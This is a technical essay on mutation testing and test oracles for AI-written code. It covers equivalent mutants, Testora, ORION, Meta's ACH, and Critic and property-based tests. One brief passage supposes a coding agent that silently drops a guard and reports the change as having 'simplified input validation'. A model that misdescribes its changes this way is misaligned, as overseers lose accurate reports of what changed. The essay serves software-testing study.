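Tests that pass on the change they were meant to catch can still become hardening tests for the next change, though somebody should first check that the behaviour they record is right. In the month from 11 November 2025, 7,987 of the 8,797 tests from the two methods were of this kind.

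### A guard removed on purpose

Suppose the bank decides to record refunds as negative withdrawals and asks an agent to allow them. The agent has to remove or loosen the guard, so the test for M1 fails, just as it did after the careless rewrite. A difference from the parent shows that behaviour has changed, but you have to know what people intended to tell whether the change is a fault.

From the request, a reviewer can tell why −5 is now acceptable, but not whether `withdraw` should still refuse zero. The request contains no reason to delete the log entry, so that deletion would still be suspicious.

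Intended changes are much more common than accidental ones. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) presents Testora, a tool that generates tests for a pull request and runs them on the code before and after it. Behaviour differed in 100 of 525 pull requests to four Python projects. In a separate sample of 164 differences that Pradel labelled by hand, 139 were intended and 25 were not. Reporting every difference in this sample as a fault would have been wrong about 85% of the time.

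An unintended difference can be a regression or an accidental fix. One change to SciPy's statistics functions stopped a function from raising an error when it received only a single sample. This was a regression, much like the lost guard in `withdraw`. A change meant to speed up pandas also removed an error, which had occurred when a program grouped data by a column with missing values. That error was a bug, so the change fixed it by accident. Testora found 19 regressions and 11 accidental fixes.

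To separate intended from unintended differences, Testora gives a language model the pull request's title, description and discussion. The model answers five questions, such as whether the test uses valid inputs and whether the new result matches the developer's intention. GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, found 60% of the unintended differences, and 58% of its warnings were correct. When Pradel asked it only whether the difference was intended, it found 91% of the unintended ones, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

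*Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes ORION, a tool that tries to establish what a change is meant to do before any test runs. For each changed function, a language model writes one list of behaviour that must stay the same and another of behaviour that should change. ORION generates tests from these lists, runs them on both versions of the code, and uses the lists again to judge the differences. For the request about the error message, the refusal of negative amounts would belong on the first list and the wording of the message on the second.

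The researchers tested ORION on 154 pull requests, half of which had introduced a regression.

| Tool | Regressions found (of 77) | False alarms (of 77) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION with DeepSeek V3.2 | 49 | 34 | 0.61 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 13 | 0.52 |
| Codex | 14 | 10 | 0.28 |

The F1 score combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of regressions found. ORION has the highest score of the three, but a tool that flagged every pull request would score 0.67 on this benchmark, because half of the pull requests contain a regression. The counts are more informative than the score. ORION finds more regressions than Claude Code but raises more than twice as many false alarms. In 11 of ORION's 49 successes, the evidence did not clearly match the regression that developers reported.

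The lists helped mainly with deciding what to test. When Fu and colleagues had the model write tests directly from the change, without the lists or the analysis behind them, the share of regressions found fell from 64% to 26%. When they withheld the lists and the stated purpose only from the final judgment, the share fell to 61%. A written list of what must not change could therefore be useful even if a person makes the final decision.

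ORION issued only 28 warnings on 1,459 recent pull requests to four well-known projects, which is hard to reconcile with its many false alarms on the benchmark. Nine no longer applied to the current code. The researchers inspected the other 19 and found nine likely bugs, eight of which the projects' maintainers confirmed. The ninth came from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that had removed checks for imaginary values. The maintainers were still discussing it when the study appeared, so even people who know a project well may not immediately agree on whether a missing check is a bug.

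All of these tools depend on a description of what the change is for, and that description may be very short. Harman and colleagues imagine a pull request titled "add location details to lookup query", with a summary that only refers back to the title. Even this is enough to dismiss a test that requires an empty location field, but it gives no information about behaviour the developer never thought of. They also warn against having a language model supply the missing information by summarising the code, because the summary would describe what the code does, including its mistakes.

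This problem is worse when an agent writes the description. If the agent that dropped the guard reports that it "simplified input validation", a tool that treats that report as evidence of intent may classify the loss as deliberate. The user's original request is better evidence because it existed before the change. For `withdraw`, the request covers only an error message, so a person should review any other difference.

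That person still needs to know what the bank wants. The engineers at Meta had just submitted the changes they were asked about, but someone supervising an agent may never have read the code. Almost anyone would object to a negative withdrawal that increases a balance. A message that `withdraw` no longer adds to the log is harder to judge, and a supervisor who doesn't know that the monthly statements depend on the log might well approve the change.

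## Equivalent mutants and how to sort the survivors

Premise 5 is that people or tools can sort surviving mutants reliably. A person can sort the five survivors of `withdraw` by hand, but real projects have far more. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, 8,512 mutants of code around 50 pull requests survived the existing tests of the scientific library SciPy.

### A change that makes no difference

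University of Washington's *Mutation-based Testing* (2022), a set of course slides, illustrates equivalence with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. In Python it might read:

```python
def minimum(a, b):
    return a if a < b else b
```

Suppose a function uses `a < b` to decide which of the two values to return, and a tool replaces `<` with `<=`. The comparisons differ only when `a` equals `b`, and then the function returns the same value either way, so no test can kill this mutant. M2 makes almost the same kind of edit to `withdraw`, but it allows a withdrawal of zero, so a test can kill it. The mutation operator alone therefore doesn't determine whether a mutant is equivalent.

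Let *D* be the set of permitted inputs, and let *P*(*x*) be everything that matters about what program *P* does on input *x*, including returned values, errors and changes to stored data. A mutant *M* is equivalent to *P* if

*M*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) for every *x* in *D*

Somebody has to choose both *D* and what matters. Jia and Harman describe a study of eight equivalent mutants that identified four common situations: the changed code never runs, the change affects only speed, the change affects only internal state, and no input can trigger a difference. The internal-state category is risky because someone who thought of the log in `withdraw` as internal would classify M6, which deletes the log entry, as equivalent.

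### Why no procedure can decide every case

No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, and Jia and Harman credit the proof for mutants to Budd and Angluin (1982). A short argument uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Take any program `search` and call it from this function:

```python
def f():
    search()
    return 0
```

A mutant of this function could return 1 instead of 0. The two versions would be equivalent only if `search` runs forever, because if it finishes they return different numbers. A procedure that could always decide equivalence could then decide whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

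This rules out a method that works for every mutant, but many cases are easy. Showing that a mutant is not equivalent is often easier than showing that it is, because one test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant is enough. If a search finds no such test, the mutant may be equivalent or merely stubborn, a term that *Equivalent, Redundant, Trivial and Stubborn Mutants* (2016) uses for mutants that few test inputs detect.

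In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, a language model had up to eight attempts to kill each surviving mutant. It killed 41% in each of SciPy and the quantum-computing framework Qiskit, and 72% in pandas, leaving the rest unresolved. The eighth attempt accounted for at most 4.3% of the kills in any project, so more attempts would probably have resolved few of the remaining cases.

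### How unknown equivalents blur the score

Suppose a suite kills 70 of 100 mutants. If none of the 30 survivors is equivalent, the mutation score is 70%. If all 30 are, the score is 70 / (100 − 30), or 100%. Until someone examines the survivors, the true score could be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

Published estimates do little to narrow this range. Jia and Harman report that 10 to 40% of mutants are equivalent. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) notes that researchers studying cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, remove 17 to 22% of all mutants as equivalent. Removing the same share from the example would raise its score from 70% to between 84 and 90% without changing the tests.

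*Bounded Loops* (2026) argues that researchers should judge whether a mutant is equivalent by inspecting it against the specification, and never by whether the tests detected it. It explains that treating every missed mutant as equivalent makes the measurement worthless, because the score would be perfect however weak the tests were. For `withdraw`, this would exclude all five survivors and give a score of 3 out of 3, even though two of them lack the guard on non-positive amounts and the log entry.

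A team that needs only a score can inspect a random sample of the survivors. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* sampled 30 of 165 survivors and classified 6.7% of the sample as unkillable (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 21.3%). Sampling is less useful for finding lost requirements, because the sample may miss the one mutant that represents the missing log entry.

### M8 and the meaning of a permitted amount

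M8 replaces `amount <= 0` with `amount < 1`. The two conditions give different results only for amounts strictly between 0 and 1. If `withdraw` counts in whole cents, no such amount exists and M8 is equivalent. If it counts in dollars, the original allows a withdrawal of 0.5 but M8 rejects it, so a test that withdraws 0.5 from 100 and expects 99.5 would kill M8.

Neither the code nor its one-sentence documentation specifies the unit. Whether M8 is equivalent therefore depends on an unwritten requirement, and more analysis of the function cannot settle it.

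One automated method that Jia and Harman describe makes this dependence explicit. It expresses the difference between a program and its mutant as a constraint on the input, and the mutant is equivalent if no input satisfies the constraint. For M8, the constraint is 0 < `amount` < 1, which no whole number satisfies but 0.5 does, so someone has to tell the solver whether to consider fractions. In a language such as C, a programmer might already have done this by declaring `amount` as an integer, but the Python function has no such declaration.

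Thinking about M8 could also lead someone to notice a missing guard, even though no mutant represents it. Suppose the bank allows only whole amounts. The original `withdraw` would still accept 0.5 if another program sent it by mistake, and M8 would still accept 1.5. Neither version enforces the rule, so the team might want to add a guard.

An "equivalent" verdict can also go out of date. If the bank decides that M8 is equivalent and later asks an agent to support foreign currencies, conversion may produce fractions of a cent. A test could then kill M8, but M8 might still be on a list of mutants to ignore. A team should record the reason for the verdict ("all amounts are whole cents") and recheck the verdict when that assumption changes.

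### Four kinds of survivor

A person using the list has to separate equivalent mutants from the rest and also decide whether a difference in behaviour matters.

| Kind of survivor | Example in `withdraw` | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | M8, if all amounts are whole numbers | Set it aside and record why |
| Missing test | M1, M4 and M6 | Add a test or an assertion |
| Difference nobody cares about | A mutant that changes the wording of an error message | Let it survive |
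| Undecided requirement | M2, and M8 until somebody settles the unit | Ask a person who can decide |

M4 rejects a withdrawal of the whole balance. According to the documentation, the function fails if funds are insufficient, and a balance of 100 is sufficient for a withdrawal of 100, so the suite is clearly missing a test that kills M4. It is just as clearly missing one that kills M1. Only someone who knows that the monthly statements depend on the log would put M6 in the same group.

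For M2, the bank has to decide whether `withdraw` should refuse zero. If it should, the team needs a test that kills M2. If the bank doesn't mind either way, M2 can survive. If the bank wants to allow zero, M2 is correct, and a test that killed it would protect a fault in the original code.

Language models can help to identify undecided requirements. When Egashira and colleagues built TestSuiteBench, they had a model decide whether each mutant that survived a set of trial tests did so because the tests were weak or because the specification was ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. An agent then corrected the specification using the reference tests. This worked because the researchers treated an existing program as the authority on correct behaviour. They acknowledge that their specifications, tests and mutants therefore inherit that program's bugs and incidental behaviour. The same procedure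 would settle M2 by noting that `withdraw` currently refuses zero, but that isn't evidence that the bank wants it to.

Equivalent mutants can also be useful, since some of them reveal code that the programmer could delete. For example, a function in the University of Washington slides computes an average in two ways but returns only one result. A mutant that changes the unused calculation is equivalent because the function still returns the same value.

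### Tests that freeze incidental behaviour

A team that tries to kill every non-equivalent mutant will end up writing tests for differences nobody cares about. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a Java list created with room for 64 items. A mutant creates it with room for 16, and the list grows automatically when it needs more space. A test that checks the initial capacity would kill the mutant, but it would also fail when somebody changed the capacity for good reasons. Google's tool filters out many such mutants before developers see them.

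*POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for inferring formal conditions on a program's results, contains a similar case. A function must return the points closest to a given origin, in any order. A mutant returned the right points in a different order and failed a test that expected one particular order. The researchers removed the mutant because it was not a bug. An ordinary mutation tool would have recorded a kill and raised the score.

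These tests cause more trouble when agents make the changes. Suppose a team had killed the error-message mutant by asserting the exact text "insufficient funds". When the user asked for a message that includes the available balance, this test would have failed along with the tests for the guard and the log. The supervisor would have had to separate one false alarm from two real losses. An agent that treated the failing test as a requirement might also have kept the old wording instead of adding the balance.

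*SWE-ABS* (2026), a method for strengthening the tests in coding benchmarks, checks for this problem by running the tests on alternative correct versions of a program. If a test rejects one of them, it is too specific to a single solution. A team could apply the same check before adopting tests written to kill mutants, although someone would first have to establish that the alternatives are correct.

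Letting the error-message mutant survive is also a decision about requirements, since by Hyrum's Law some other program may depend on the wording.

### Comparing compiled programs

Sorting mutants by hand can be slow and error-prone. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) mentions a study in which classifying 1,230 mutants took six person-months, or about 47 minutes per mutant at 160 working hours a month. *Cerebro* (2021) cites early research in which people misjudged about 20% of mutants.

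The simplest automated check is Trivial Compiler Equivalence. A tool compiles the original and the mutant, and if the compiled programs are identical, the mutant must be equivalent. This works because compilers simplify code. In the example with two averages, an optimising compiler could remove the unused calculation from both versions, leaving identical programs. If `amount` were an integer, a C compiler could also translate `amount <= 0` and `amount < 1` into the same instruction, which would show that M8 is equivalent.

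The check misses most equivalent mutants, because equivalent programs often compile to different code. According to *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017), it identifies about 30%. In an experiment that Jia and Harman describe, constraint solving identified about 48% across 11 programs.

### Language models as judges of equivalence

*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches with language models. It used 3,302 pairs of an original method and its mutant in Java and 1,088 in C, with half of the pairs for training and half for testing. Each F1 score below is the average of the scores for equivalent and non-equivalent mutants, so an approach has to do well on both to score high.

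| Method | F1 in Java | F1 in C |
|---|---|---|
| Best compiler comparison | 51% | 10% |
| Best conventional machine-learning method | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-4, asked without examples | 54% | 19% |
| Best language model trained on labelled mutants | 87% | 92% |

The best results in each language came from fairly small code models fine-tuned for this task. GPT-4 did little better than a tool that calls every mutant non-equivalent, which would score about 46% in Java and 14% in C. But the study used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and no reasoning models, so its results are weak evidence about current models.

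The compiler's scores are also misleadingly low because the researchers counted the many cases where programs did not compile in their set-up as wrong answers. When they counted these cases as non-equivalent instead, every "equivalent" verdict from the compiler was correct. A team can therefore discard the mutants that a compiler identifies as equivalent and use other methods for the rest.

The trained models may do worse on a new code base. The pairs all came from 19 Java and 18 C programs, and Shu and colleagues divided them at random, so the models had probably trained on other mutants of the programs they were tested on. Training on both languages together helped some models and hurt others. The study did not include Python or any other language without declared types, where cases like M8 are harder to settle from the code.

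The errors are especially relevant to guards. Of 129 mistakes that Shu and colleagues examined, 32 came from overlooking a condition that earlier code had established, and 33 from misjudging which values satisfy a changed comparison. In one of those 33, the model classified a mutant of an aircraft collision-avoidance program as equivalent to the original, although the original checked that the vertical separation was at least the required minimum (`>=`) and the mutant checked that it was exactly the minimum (`==`).

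### Meta's ACH

Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system that keeps equivalent mutants away from engineers altogether. ACH, short for Automated Compliance Hardener, makes a small number of mutants that represent one particular concern. In their study the concern was privacy, and the language model was Llama 3.1 70B. The system works as follows:

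1. The model receives a description of the concern, such as an earlier privacy fault, and plants a similar fault in a piece of code.
2. ACH keeps the mutant if it compiles and passes the existing tests.
3. A second use of the model judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original.
4. If not, the model writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant.
5. ACH runs the test on both versions and sends it to an engineer if it works.

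Engineers review only the tests, each of which has already killed a mutant. Because no test can kill an equivalent mutant, such a mutant can waste computing time at step 4 but cannot lead to a test that engineers have to review.

Foster and colleagues applied ACH to 10,795 Android classes (units of code) across seven Meta platforms. It produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. A quarter of these were identical to the original code. The detector classified 4,660 as non-equivalent, and ACH generated 571 tests from them. Nearly half of the tests (277) added no line coverage, so a team selecting tests by coverage would have discarded them.

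The researchers classified 381 mutants by hand to evaluate the detector. When they counted "unsure" answers as "equivalent", the detector's precision (the share of its "equivalent" verdicts that were correct) was 0.79, and its recall (the share of equivalent mutants it found) was 0.47.

Misleading comments caused many of the errors. In 93 of the 381 mutants, the model had only added a comment, such as a note that the code now skipped a check on inactivated users. These comments could lead the detector to report a fault that wasn't there. Removing them made the mutants identical to the original, so a plain text comparison could discard them. With this preprocessing, and with identical copies included in the count, precision rose to 0.95 and recall to 0.96.

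Foster and colleagues don't interpret these figures as proof that the model is good at judging equivalence. Most of the model's mutants either clearly changed the behaviour or changed nothing, and the person who classified them had to think noticeably longer about only 10 of the 381. Conventional tools produce more subtle cases, such as M8, so the same detector might do worse on their mutants.

In review sessions for Messenger and WhatsApp, engineers accepted 73% of 191 tests. Of the tests they rated for relevance, they judged 36% to be definitely or possibly related to privacy. They often accepted the others because these covered a tricky case or added coverage. The Messenger team accepted 90% and the WhatsApp team 56%, a difference that Foster and colleagues think may be due to team culture.

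These results show that a system can spare people from inspecting equivalent mutants, but not that it can recognise an undecided requirement. ACH's instructions to the model describe the original code as correct, so a test may preserve behaviour that nobody chose. ACH also produced no test for most of the 4,660 mutants. An engineer who sees only the tests learns nothing about these unresolved mutants, which might include the one that matters to someone overseeing an agent.

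### The cost of a wrong "equivalent" verdict

If a detector wrongly classifies an equivalent mutant as killable, a person or a model wastes time trying to kill it. Classifying a killable mutant as equivalent is worse, because the mutant is removed from the list and nobody writes a test to kill it. Foster and colleagues therefore value precision more than recall. Even after preprocessing, 9 of the 192 mutants that their method classified as equivalent were not, or about one in 21.

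The second error is worst when the mutant breaks an invariant. Suppose a detector classifies M1, which lacks the guard on non-positive amounts, as equivalent. If the team has already excluded M8, the mutation score rises from 3 out of 7 (43%) to 3 out of 6 (50%). An agent can still delete the guard without failing a test, but M1 is no longer on the list of survivors, where the team could have seen that the guard was untested.

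This verdict could be plausible if the bank's website already rejects negative amounts, so that no current caller can send −50 to `withdraw`. If *D* contains only the amounts that the website lets through, M1 is equivalent. But a guard exists for inputs that are not supposed to arrive, and a new mobile app might not check for them. For a mutant that removes or weakens a guard, *D* should include the inputs that the guard rejects, and a person should confirm any verdict that depends on every caller sending valid inputs.

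## Where tests get their idea of correct behaviour

Premise 6 is that tests that kill mutants check for the behaviour people want. Mutation analysis can't establish this, because it treats the existing program as correct. If the program is wrong, a test can kill mutants by asserting the wrong result. The difficulty of deciding what result a test should expect is called the oracle problem.

### A perfect score for a wrong function

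Suppose an agent writes a small function for the bank's website that should allow a withdrawal if the account holds enough money:

```python
def can_withdraw(balance, amount):
    return amount < balance
```

The comparison should be `<=`, because a customer with 100 may withdraw 100. The agent runs the function on three inputs and turns the results into a test:

```python
def test_can_withdraw():
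    assert can_withdraw(100, 99) == True
    assert can_withdraw(100, 100) == False
    assert can_withdraw(100, 101) == False
```

A mutation tool could replace `<` with any of the other five comparison operators, or replace the whole condition with `True` or `False`. The test fails on all seven mutants, so the mutation score is 100%.

The mutant with `<=` is the correct function, and only the middle assertion kills it. Without that assertion, the mutant would survive, and a person reading the list of survivors might notice that it is better than the original. The assertion will also fail when somebody corrects the function, so the correction will look like a regression.

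Every deterministic program has a suite like this, whether the program is right or wrong. If a mutant *M* is not equivalent to the program *P*, then *M*(*x*) ≠ *P*(*x*) for some permitted input *x*, and a test asserting that the output for *x* equals *P*(*x*) kills *M*. One such test for each such mutant gives a perfect score, even if nobody has considered what the program should do.

What a test can reveal therefore depends on where its expected result comes from.

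| Source of the expected result | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Parent version | Any change from earlier behaviour | Whether the earlier behaviour was right |
| The agent's own tests | Code that contradicts the agent's understanding of the task | A misunderstanding that affects both code and tests |
| A second model | Mistakes that only the first model makes | Mistakes that both make, and requirements that neither can see |
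| Examples from a person | A wrong result on those inputs | A wrong result on other inputs |
| General properties | Violations on inputs that nobody thought of | Wrong results that satisfy the property |
| Formal specification | Violations on any permitted input, if a proof covers the real code | Requirements that the specification omits or misstates |

### The parent version

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* examined generated tests that enforced a planted fault. Of the tests that the researchers could compare with the parent version, 99.8% asserted behaviour that the parent did not have. Running every generated test on the parent would therefore have flagged nearly all of them. It would also have flagged every correct test of an intended change, so somebody would still have had to check the expected results.

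Without such a check, 83 to 91% of these tests, depending on the project, still enforced their fault at the end of the period studied, which covered up to 49 later pull requests. Most of the others stopped doing so because developers had rewritten the faulty code. The projects' own tests eventually failed on the fault in 36% of cases in SciPy, 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit.

### Tests that agents write for their own code

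An agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in both, even if it never tampers with a test. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) studied workflows where one model does both. Generating tests from faulty code lowered fault detection from 25% to about 14%, according to the summary of their results in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*.

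In one SciPy example from the regression-testing study, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error, and the generated test required that error. In each project, between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error. These tests look just like one that protects the guard in `withdraw`, so a reviewer can't tell them apart by their form.

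Other tests check almost nothing. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) analysed 86,156 test-file changes from 33,596 pull requests by five agents: Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They searched the added lines for assertions and sorted the changes into eight categories.

Five categories count as weak:

- no assertion at all
- only checks that something exists
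- only true-or-false assertions that compare no values
- only checks that the code called a mock, a stand-in for another part of the system
- only comparisons with a stored snapshot of earlier output

The three strong categories are (1) comparisons with a value, (2) checks for an error, a type or the contents of a collection, and (3) combinations of these. By this measure, 80.2% of the changes were weak.

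That figure probably makes the tests look worse than they are. If an agent adds a few lines to an existing test file, the assertions may be in the part it did not change. In newly created files, where this can't happen, the share of strong changes ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, and Codex accounts for 65% of the pull requests. The automatic classification matched human labels in 86.7% of a sample of 384.

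A test can be rated strong and still be wrong or incomplete. A new file containing T1 and T2 would reach the highest category because T1 compares a value and T2 checks for an error, yet neither checks the log or the guard on non-positive amounts. The test of `can_withdraw` would also count as strong because it compares values. The same checks would presumably count as weak if they were written in the more usual form, `assert can_withdraw(100, 99)`.

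Banik and colleagues also found that only 18.2% of test changes in feature work were strong, compared with 25.6% in bug fixes. They suggest that agents write better assertions when verification is an explicit part of the task. An automatic check for new test files without assertions would take little effort and would catch tests like T3, but it would miss a precise assertion of the wrong result.

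### A second model as critic

In July 2026, Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, reported two experiments in which one model tried to improve another's tests:

1. A model called the Tester writes a first suite for a Python module.
2. A mutation tool runs the suite and lists the surviving mutants.
3. A second model, the Critic, receives the survivors and the exact change in each, and writes tests to kill them.
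4. The system discards any new test that fails on the original program, reruns the mutation analysis, and gives the Critic the remaining survivors.

The process ends after four rounds, or after two in a row without a new kill. No model judges the results. The Tester was always Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and the Critic was either the same model or OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra.

In the first experiment, Otterson could compare results for four of the five modules. On those four, the process with a Claude Critic killed every mutant that a single round of test writing killed, plus 105 more.

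An early analysis also misleadingly favoured the OpenAI Critic over the Claude Critic, because the software had cut off Claude's long replies at 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text), rejected the incomplete tests and recorded no kills. The OpenAI Critic was recorded as killing 217 mutants that the Claude Critic missed, while the Claude Critic killed none that the OpenAI Critic missed. The p-value, the probability of a result this lopsided if the Critics were equally good, was 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶. The rejection notes listed other reasons, and only a review of the finished analysis revealed the problem.

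After the correction, the difference was five mutants to none (p = 0.0625). Of the 217 kills, 32 no longer counted as a difference because the Claude Critic also killed those mutants in the rerun. The other 185 were in a module that Otterson had to exclude because every rerun failed for technical reasons.

Another weakness of the first experiment was that each Critic started from a different first suite, and suites from the same Tester varied widely. In five attempts at one module, they killed between 50 and 168 mutants. For the second experiment, Otterson therefore froze the first suite and had both Critics continue from identical copies. This experiment used four modules, with five first suites for each.

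| Module | Remaining survivors killed by the Claude Critic | Advantage of the OpenAI Critic (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| idna | 99% | 1 |
| rag-guard | 87% | 7 |
| packaging | 77% | 20 |
| graph-guard | 50% | 44 |
| Average | 78% | 18 |

The 78% figure has an uncertainty interval of 59 to 94%, and the 18-point figure has one of 4 to 35 points. Otterson treats the comparison between the Critics as a pilot, partly because one run accounts for 39 of the OpenAI Critic's 66 additional kills. In that run, Claude's first reply broke a formatting rule and its second reached a new limit of 32,000 tokens. Without that run, the gap falls to 13 points.

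The results for graph-guard look more like a difference in ability. The Claude Critic killed 5 of the 10 surviving mutants in every run, while the OpenAI Critic killed all 10 in four runs out of five. However, the experiment tests each model together with its surrounding software, and two of the four modules come from Otterson's own projects.

### What more kills show about correctness

A Critic can make a test suite more sensitive to changes, but the suite's expected results may still be wrong. Otterson calls mutant kills a proxy for fault detection and only a partial answer to the oracle problem.

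Otterson classifies tests that fail on the original program as having a wrong oracle, and 19 of them were discarded in the valid runs of the first experiment. Discarding such tests makes sense for an established package like idna, but for code an agent has just written, it leads into the Regression Only Trap, because the discarded test may be right.

Suppose a Critic receives the surviving `<=` mutant of `can_withdraw`. If it correctly asserts that a customer with 100 can withdraw 100, the test fails on the original code and the system discards it. The mutant survives, so the Critic tries again. If it now wrongly asserts that the customer can't withdraw 100, the test passes on the original, kills the mutant and raises the score to 100%.

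Premise 6 is therefore not true in general. Tests that kill mutants preserve the program's current behaviour, which is valuable once somebody has checked that the behaviour is correct. A team could learn more from the same process by showing the discarded tests to a person, because each one shows a difference between the program's behaviour and a model's prediction. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* similarly recommends that tools report a failing generated test as a possible fault instead of repairing or discarding it.

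### Whether a second opinion is independent

A second model or a second implementation can supply expected results without copying the program's output, but it may make the same mistake. In *agentic testing*, Luu (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write software for the Zstd compression format under 26 different instructions. One instruction was to use differential testing, which runs several implementations on the same input and compares the results. In 160 runs, no agent wrote two complete implementations. Where the technique could have caught a bug, the agents wrote the same logic twice and repeated the bug.

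Giving the second model different information may help more. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, wrote a business requirement for each of 10 real Java bugs and asked five models for test oracles without showing them the code. The oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program under test. This was a small pilot, and Ma derived the requirements from the developers' fixes, so the relevant behaviour was already in writing. A model given only the one-sentence documentation of `withdraw` would have no reason to expect a log entry.

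### Examples from a person

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". The practical problem is how to ask the user as few questions as possible.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, has a language model write several candidate programs and tests. It then looks for tests that give different results across the candidates and asks the user whether the expected result is right. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether `[1, 2, 2]` and `[2, 2, 3]` should give `[2, 2]`. If the user says no, TiCoder rejects the candidates that keep duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it, though the tasks were small benchmark problems.

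This approach would work well for `can_withdraw`. Candidates with `<` and `<=` give different results only when the amount equals the balance, so the user would be asked whether a customer with a balance of 100 can withdraw 100. A bank employee could answer that without reading any code. A surviving mutant could serve as the second candidate, so each survivor would give the user a question to answer. But if every candidate left out the log entry, the user would never see a question about it, because the candidates would not differ on that point.

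The blog post *ai generated tests as ceremony* (2026) calls tests without human engagement "mere ceremony". The TiCoder study suggests that even a few answers from a person may help, at least on small problems.

### Properties that hold for every input

A property-based test states a rule for all inputs and checks it on many generated ones. This example uses the Python library Hypothesis:

```python
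@given(balance=st.integers(0, 1000),
       amount=st.integers(-1000, 1000))
def test_withdrawal_never_adds_money(balance, amount):
    account = Account(balance=balance)
    try:
        withdraw(account, amount)
    except ValueError:
        pass
    assert 0 <= account.balance <= balance
```

Whoever writes this test doesn't have to think of negative amounts, because Hypothesis will generate some. Without the guard, those amounts will raise the balance and make the test fail. But the rule still comes from someone who knows that a withdrawal should never add money.

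Among the earlier mutants of `withdraw`, this test would kill M1, M3 and M5. M8 is equivalent to the original for whole amounts, so it is left out and the score is 3 out of 7, or 43%. T1 to T3 have the same score, but they kill M7 instead of M1 and so leave the guard unprotected. The property doesn't cover the log, and a version of `withdraw` that refused every request would satisfy it, so a team still needs ordinary examples.

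In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* (ICML 2026), Holloway, Wang and colleagues had language models write property-based tests for two sets of programming tasks. Of the programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 that had passed their unit tests, 2.8 to 15.3% failed a generated property. On one set of tasks, 3.6 to 7.4% of the programs that had also passed a hidden test suite still failed a generated property. Using different models to write the properties did not account for these failure rates.

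A failure doesn't prove that the program is wrong, because the model may have written a wrong property. However, a manual check found that 26% of the failures exposed real bugs in the benchmarks' own reference solutions, which were supposed to define correct answers.

Developers of widely used software have confirmed some of these findings too. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* describes an agent that infers properties from a Python package's code and documentation, then reports violations. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried two such tools on ten programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the rest and fixed 23. The tools did worse where little of a program's behaviour was observable, which would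 also make a missing log entry hard to detect.

Agents told to use property-based tests often write weak ones. When Luu told agents to use the property-testing library QuickCheck, 63 of 160 runs checked only one property. Many tests also used completely random data, which a Zstd decoder rejects immediately, so they never reached the difficult code. Agents given no special instructions produced fully correct programs more often than the average across all conditions.

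### Accepting code without reading it

In *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code*, Lavigne (2026) considers what it would take to use AI-written code in production without reading it. For Lavigne, reviewing code means reading it line by line, while verifying it means confirming that it is correct through review, machine-enforceable constraints, or both. After an experiment, Lavigne's rule changed from always reviewing such code to always verifying it.

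According to a published summary of the experiment, Lavigne combined property-based tests with mutation testing. The task was at the level of FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in replacing multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz", and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz".

A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of the experiment called the choice of FizzBuzz "extremely misleading" because it is self-contained and easy to verify. The commenter argued that in larger systems, people also have to consider performance and whether the code will allow for future growth.

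FizzBuzz also avoids the oracle problem. Its full specification fits in one sentence, so anyone can write properties that determine every result. The experiment shows that the two techniques can replace reading the code when the requirements are complete and in writing. `withdraw` doesn't meet that condition, because whoever tests it has to know that monthly statements depend on a log.

### Using mutants to test a specification

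A formal specification states the required behaviour in a language that a computer can check. In Dafny, a programming language built for this, a programmer writes preconditions for the inputs and postconditions for the results, and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets the postconditions for every input that satisfies the preconditions. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than passing tests, but the specification may require too little.

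Mutation can expose this weakness. A tool changes the program and reruns the verifier with the original specification. If the program now behaves differently but the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't protect the behaviour that changed. In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) applied 40 mutation operators to 794 Dafny programs. They examined some of the undetected mutants by hand and found five weak specifications in real projects, or one for every 241 lines of code.

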